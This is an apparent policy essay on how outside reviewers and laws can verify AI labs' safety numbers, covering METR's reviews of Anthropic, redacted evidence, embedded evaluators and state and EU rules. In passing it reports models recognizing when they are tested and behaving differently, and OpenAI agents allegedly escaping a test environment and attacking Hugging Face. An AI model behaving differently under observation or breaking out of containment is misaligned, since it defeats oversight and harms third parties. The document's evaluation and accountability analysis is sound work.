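If the model recognized 43% of the attempts, the share Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.2 in its own tests, the rate in the rest would be 5.3%. If it recognized 90%, the rate would be 30%. This calculation assumes that the recognized requests were otherwise no different from the rest, which may not be true. The score table would be the same in each case, so a validator would confirm the 3.0%. A re-run would probably confirm it too, since the model could recognize the test again.

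METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, and its main concern was also test recognition. According to a later review, the public version left out five passages, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR noted some mild misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment hadn't caught, and suspected there was more. Such evidence can expose a weak test because it comes from outside the test.

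METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers of a system card published on launch day don't have that reassurance. Anthropic sent METR a revised report on March 3. METR reviewed both versions but recommended that readers start with its review of the original.

Reviewers may be more likely to detect the problem if they can test a model before it is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists test recognition as one reason why testing the final version shortly before release isn't enough. With access throughout training, a reviewer could compare early and late versions to see whether the model became better behaved or just better at spotting tests. Even then, METR's argument implies that if a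 model's reasoning doesn't mention testing, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognize the test.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on whether its models could automate research. Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of the relevant tests for Anthropic to use them to rule this out, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it met the threshold.

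METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) draws on a private document with the survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster progress. Five of the 16 employees surveyed initially chose an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had misunderstood the question or changed their minds. But one never directly answered it again, so the accurate result was 15 "no" answers and one missing answer.

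A validator could have caught this error. If the survey's score table had kept the original answers, it would have shown 11 people at the lowest option and five above it, and the claim of "none" would have failed the recomputation rule. Anthropic would then have had to record each changed answer, and one row would have been blank. Anthropic disclosed the five original answers in its system card, but not the missing reply.

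METR's more serious objections were to the survey itself. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." An employee who saw a 45% chance would have ticked the same box as one who saw no chance, so even unanimous answers couldn't show that the risk was very low. The survey's title also mentioned the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see." METR thought this wording might lead people to understate what the model could do. It also noted that only employees whose answers implied higher risk got a follow-up message.

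METR doubts that employees can estimate these effects well, because its own trials with software developers showed how hard it is to get accurate answers about how AI affects people's work. The conclusion also went further than the question, since research could speed up enormously without the model replacing a whole researcher if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

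METR (2026) nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use with no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research. The conclusion was right, but the number Anthropic offered did very little to support it. METR said the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed without outside evidence.

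Anthropic asked for no specific redactions, but the report had never included much of the evidence, such as internal test suites and the full survey. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published that evidence. This is a gap in the process, because a company can avoid a review of its redactions by leaving material out from the start. METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result and removed that issue from its updated review. It also recommended adding a "<1%" option, surveying more people and using neutral wording.

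### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

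A validator that compared the sentence with the record would have passed it, since 1.97 is less than 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two," and I think that's clearly correct, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. The public sentence gave the false impression that the estimate was meaningfully below 2.

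METR saw the private report and extensive internal data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, and METR says the review describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

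The same work produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff on site for eleven weeks and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and forecasts, but didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

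METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. The table gives several estimates of how fast models' scores on the index are rising compared with the earlier rate.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
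| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how hard the test items are. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. A program with the scores could reproduce every row of the table, but it couldn't determine which row best describes Anthropic's progress.

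METR also had a number from informal Slack polls, which it treated as very loose evidence. Staff, voting with emoji, said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This doesn't contradict an estimate of two, because someone who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for the same training run, and the extra experiments may not be worth much. Even if a record held the poll's exact wording and every vote, a reader would still need to know how research works to see that the poll doesn't measure how fast the models improve.

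### Most of the best evidence redacted

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details were confidential and could help rival developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

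Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), reads METR as implying that the public numbers are only the part of its case it was allowed to publish, and that the redacted evidence makes the case stronger. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Readers might not have been persuaded even if they had seen it.

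Anthropic has a real reason for secrecy, because details of how it speeds up research could help competitors do the same, which might be dangerous. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, objects more broadly that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on reviewers' opaque judgment. Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way of measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. I find the objection persuasive for anything other researchers need to learn from. If METR finds a good way to interpret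 an internal metric but can't describe it, the next reviewer has to start again.

Private review is still much better than no review. Without it, the public would have known only that the speedup was "not yet" a factor of two. Reviewers are best used for evidence that a laboratory can't publish, and they should push back when a laboratory claims it can't publish evidence that it could.

### What reviewers may see and publish

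METR's first reviews gave Anthropic more control than its later ones. In the May 2026 review, Anthropic could veto publication, though it neither did so nor redacted anything. The same was true of an October review of a different part of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the October review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report.

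On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced better terms. METR's team gets employee-like access, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report. Other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace. The assessment of research speed began two months before the announcement, so that assessment doesn't show how narrow redactions will be under the new terms.

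OpenAI announced its own program in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the individual terms.

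The AEF-1 standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, explains how it applies each part. The table compares these terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with employee-like access | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Staff on site for six weeks | Model versions close to the released one; SecureBio also requests versions without safeguards |
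| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Whether models try to undermine human control | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behavior such as deception | Biological capabilities and safeguards |
| Company's power over the report | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays | Can redact confidential information and request delays | Can have confidential business information redacted, but not unfavorable results |
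| Openness about limits | METR could disclose that redactions occurred and whether they mattered | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work | Transluce published its working conditions in advance | The evaluator states if access was inadequate or redactions affected the conclusions |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot doesn't fulfill the promise.

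For a single safety number, though, a narrow scope can be enough. Transluce's question is whether a test captures the behavior it is supposed to measure, which a validator can't check. A reviewer who spends six weeks on one set of tests might learn more about those numbers than one who reaches them on the last day of a broader review. Broad access matters more for finding tests that a company ran but didn't report, since a reviewer can't ask about anything outside the agreed scope.

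Access doesn't guarantee a good review either. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. SecureBio keeps some of its questions private and checks whether models do worse on those than on the questions it shares. A lower score on the private questions could be a sign that a developer has trained on the shared ones. SecureBio gives developers only summary scores so that they can't tune a model to specific questions. This is sensible, but it prevents readers from recomputing the scores. An independent party could hold the score table and confirm the calculation instead.

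### What reviewers should disclose about themselves

Readers who rely on a reviewer's judgment need to know who the reviewer is and what might have influenced that judgment. Under the Audit Cards template by Staufer and colleagues, reviewers should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They should also report six kinds of information, including their expertise and background, their access and resources, and the integrity of the process.

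For access, the reviewer should report whether it could see inside the model, which safeguards were on, and how much time, money and computing power it had. For integrity, it should report how it was chosen, who paid and what incentives it had. Under the template, the reviewer should also state what would make the findings out of date, such as substantial further training. That would be a useful field in a claim record, because a review of July's models may not apply to November's.

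Integrity was the worst-reported item in the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues scored. Only three reports got any points for it, and none of those were among METR's three, which dated from 2024 and early 2025. METR has since disclosed much more about its work. For the November 2026 assessment, it disclosed its staffing, dates, number of interviews and redactions. It also disclosed that it took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

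Reviewers also face pressures other than money. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR let each company leave the project silently at any point before the company approved the release of its private information. None of the four did, but if a fifth had left after a bad finding, readers wouldn't have known. METR also says it needs good relationships with companies, and that this affected which redactions it challenged. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant."

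METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for this unusually frank account. But the terms of a review that supports a published safety number shouldn't allow a silent exit, for the same reason that a laboratory shouldn't be able to run ten tests and report one. The reviewer and the company should publicly log the start of each review, so that there is a record of any that are abandoned.

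### A record for each redaction

A laboratory can make secrecy itself easier to check by writing a short record for everything it withholds. No existing standard requires this, but most of the parts have precedents in METR's reviews and the Frontier Model Forum's tiers. Here is a record for the 30 harmful answers in the invented test:

```yaml
withheld: harmful_answers.txt
items: 30
reason: contains instructions that could hurt someone
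tier: private
read_in_full_by: outside auditor
auditor_accepts_reason: true
affects_conclusion: true
public_summary: "27 minor, 3 serious"
hash: b7d1...
reconsider_on: 2027-12-01
```

The auditor, not the laboratory, should fill in whether the reason is acceptable and whether the material affects the conclusion, then sign the record. Readers can see from the public summary how many of the answers were serious, which they can't tell from the 3.0% alone.

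To publish a report with redactions, the laboratory also splits the full report into passages, adds a long random string to each, and hashes them separately. It then hashes the list of those hashes to get one hash for the whole report, which the reviewer signs after reading everything. In the public version, the laboratory prints the open passages with their random strings and replaces each redacted passage with its hash. Anyone can then recompute the hash of the whole report and confirm that the public version differs from the full report only in the marked gaps.

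The random strings stop a competitor from guessing a short redacted passage and checking the guess against the passage's hash, as they do for a logged test plan.

A validator could check that every gap has a record, that each record gives a reason, and that anything affecting the conclusion has a public summary. It couldn't determine whether "could help competitors" was the real reason. Some reasons will have to be vague, as METR found when it tried to describe Anthropic's redactions. A fixed list of categories would help readers see whether a company gave public danger or commercial value as its reason for withholding most of its evidence.

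The hash is most useful once the secret no longer needs protecting. If Anthropic had published its August report in this form, it could later release the private passage about the factor of two, and anyone could confirm that the wording had not changed since August.

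## What laws and official guidance require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already requires a simple version of that redaction record. A developer that redacts a required safety document must describe the kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. For the numbers themselves, SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois require little more than a summary. The European Union's code of practice calls for methods and samples of raw outputs, but developers send most of that to a regulator instead of publishing it.

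| Instrument | In force | What it asks for | Record-keeping | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Summaries of risk assessments and results | Redacted material, five years | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Summaries | Redacted material, five years | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | Summaries and a yearly outside audit | Deployment plus five years | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
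| EU Code of Practice | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Methods, results and samples of outputs | Model documentation, ten years | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
| Official guidance | Voluntary | Methods, settings and uncertainty | None | None |

### California's SB 53

SB 53's main duties apply to companies that develop the most powerful models and have at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Fortune (2026). California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these companies to publish a transparency report no later than the day they deploy a new frontier model. The report must summarize the company's catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps the company took under its published safety framework. A system card that includes these summaries counts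 as the report.

Many safety numbers fall outside this rule. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A score on the Virology Capabilities Test would be relevant to such a risk, but GPT-5.6 Sol's score for gore almost certainly wouldn't.

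Section 22757.12 does not list what a summary must contain, even for the numbers it covers. If the invented test had used requests for help with biological weapons, the laboratory could probably comply by printing "3.0%" without stating the number of prompts or attempts or naming the judge. The legislature wrote in its findings that the public needs standardized and objective reporting, but the law sets no standard format and only encourages developers to follow industry best practice.

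SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers added this exception late and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final law caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue (California, 2025).

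The exception would probably excuse an honest mistake, such as the wrong scores Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4's DNA-screening test before the law existed. But the mistake also has to be reasonable, and if validators become common, a company that skipped an easy automatic check could find that harder to argue. The ban might also apply to a laboratory that ran a test ten times and published only the lowest rate.

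The penalty for a company that breaks its own safety framework may be the most useful provision for claim records. A company could promise in its framework to publish a claim record with every catastrophic-risk number and to withhold any number that fails the validator. If it then broke that promise to meet a launch date, the attorney general could sue. The company could still drop the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. But the penalty gives companies a reason to promise less or to write their promises vaguely.

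### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law closely follows SB 53, including its summaries and its ban on false statements. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) has the same rule on redactions as SB 53. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, a company that violates the law more than once can face a penalty three times California's maximum.

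Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a New York state office, renew it every two years and update it after material changes. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lets the office decide the statement's form and required contents, so the office could ask for structured data, though the law doesn't require it to. A company that leaves false information uncorrected can owe $1,000 a day under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). That is $365,000 a year, which is very little for a company of this size, but the penalty grows until the company corrects the error.

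Illinois passed the first of these laws to require outside audits. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes an annual compliance audit, starting on January 1, 2028, for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the auditor gets access to unredacted materials. With that access, the auditor could recompute a safety number from the run log. But a compliance audit mainly tests whether a company followed its own framework, so the auditor might confirm that the company ran a promised test but not check the score.

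California has started to build an audit system too. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that AB 1405 also sets standards for auditors' independence and integrity. The registry isn't due until January 1, 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Again, this isn't the same as checking a number. OpenAI supported the bills. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed them because it feared California would create a separate regime while national and international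 standards were still developing.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signing the Code is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, but the Commission enforces the Act's duties whether or not a company has signed. It can also fine a company that answers a formal request with incorrect or misleading information.

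Under the Code's safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models agree to send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks, large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons. The developer must also explain how it ran and scored the evaluations, how it drew out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with any applicable human baselines. A developer that met the STREAM standard would already have much of this information.

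The Model Report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show an official what a test looks like, but they are too few to confirm a low rate of harmful answers. In the invented test, 30 of 1,000 answers were harmful, so five random answers would include no harmful ones about 86% of the time. An official would need more than 90 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful one. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and it should ask for the whole score table when a number is important.

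Signatories also agree to make their evaluations reproducible, and the AI Act lets the Commission test a model itself through an API or by other technical means. European officials can therefore re-run a safety test. But the developer has to publish only a summarized Model Report, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### Official guidance on reporting

The most detailed official advice is voluntary. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, for public comment. It covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results.

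Canada's innovation department, ISED, published a broader note, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The note presents its advice as consistent with NIST AI 800-2. It recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. They should also give the equation or code for each metric. If a judge model graded the answers, they should give its version and prompt, and say how far people checked its grades. A laboratory that followed this advice would publish most of the metric definition for the invented test.

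ISED also asks for a confidence interval with almost every result. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. If another model scores 87, the intervals overlap, and the second model may be no better. But overlap is only a rough guide. A model that scored 93 would have an interval of about 86% to 97%, which overlaps the first model's interval, yet the ten-point difference would be statistically significant.

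The note recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and the developer, much like the Frontier Model Forum's tiers. It also advises evaluators to hold back a large part of a test set. It doesn't call for complete outputs, hashes or signatures.

ISED expects more evaluators to use report templates, but warns that rigid templates could encourage gaming or limit innovation. This risk is a good reason not to make every laboratory run the same test, though a much weaker reason to leave out a field for the number of attempts, because a laboratory gains nothing from gaming a field that only describes what it did.

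### Safety statements in dispute

In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In the system card, OpenAI said it was treating the model as "High" capability in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level and that OpenAI hadn't applied them.

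*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it was confident it had complied. OpenAI interprets the extra safeguards as applying to models that can also work autonomously for long periods. It has no definitive test of that ability, so it relied on what it considers reasonable proxies. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked the ability. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

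A claim record could have shown which proxy tests OpenAI used and how the model scored, but it couldn't have settled how to interpret the framework. OpenAI would have needed to write down beforehand which scores would trigger the safeguards.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, concerns statements about how safely the company runs its tests. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to have secure test environments and robust monitoring. Its caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The attorney general is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, a court order and repayment of losses, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face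 and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

OpenAI said it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found.

The complaint contains one safety number. OpenAI allegedly told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Without a definition of losing control, nobody can compare that count with another company's. The attorney general also complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If OpenAI had given hashes of its run logs to an outside auditor at the time of the tests, investigators could at least have known which logs to ask for.

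### Proposals that would go further

On November 18, Newsom's administration published recommendations that aren't law but would change California's approach. The state would set baseline standards itself, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A New York bill would require an outside verifier to report each year on whether a developer had followed its framework.

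*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals that members of the US Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates models and can block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could check run logs and repeat tests. That would help more than another required summary. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 would still apply.

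### A duty to publish data that software can read

Illinois may be the only one of these jurisdictions to require a machine-readable document. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that developers must publish their summaries in a machine-readable format. Developers could meet this requirement with much less than a claim record, because software can read the text of an ordinary web page. Even a perfectly formatted summary could omit the number of attempts.

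Financial regulators have required much more structured reporting for years. In 2009, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring listed companies to file their accounts in XBRL, a format that attaches a standard label to each figure. A program can then find a company's revenue by looking up its label.

The first labelled filings still contained errors. *Does It Add Up?* (Debreceny and colleagues, 2010) found calculation errors in roughly a quarter of early filings by about 400 large companies. A common cause was a value with the wrong sign, which is similar to reporting a safety score without stating whether higher is better. *XBRL Mandate* (Du, Vasarhelyi and Zheng, 2013) counted 4,260 errors in 4,532 filings, but the number per filing fell as companies gained experience.

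Companies at first sent the SEC labeled data in a separate file, so it could differ from the accounts that people read. The SEC later moved to Inline XBRL, which puts the labels inside the readable document. System cards could do the same by linking each printed number to its claim record. The SEC requires auditors to audit the annual accounts but not to check the labels. Most safety numbers have no such audit, so a law that copied only the format would make them easier to collect but not more reliable.

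| Instrument | Completeness | Recomputation | Authenticity | Re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summaries only | Not required | Bans false statements, but requires no proof of origin | Not required |
| RAISE Act | Summaries only | Not required | Same as SB 53 | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Summaries, machine-readable according to Morrison Foerster | Possible for an auditor, but not clearly required | Auditor sees unredacted materials | Not clearly required |
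| EU Code of Practice | Detailed, but mostly for the AI Office | Scoring method and at least five samples; more on request | No signature or hash of results | Tests must be reproducible, and the Commission can run its own |
| Network note | Detailed, but voluntary | Equation or code, without full outputs | Disclosure of conflicts of interest only | Enough detail for others to repeat the test where feasible |
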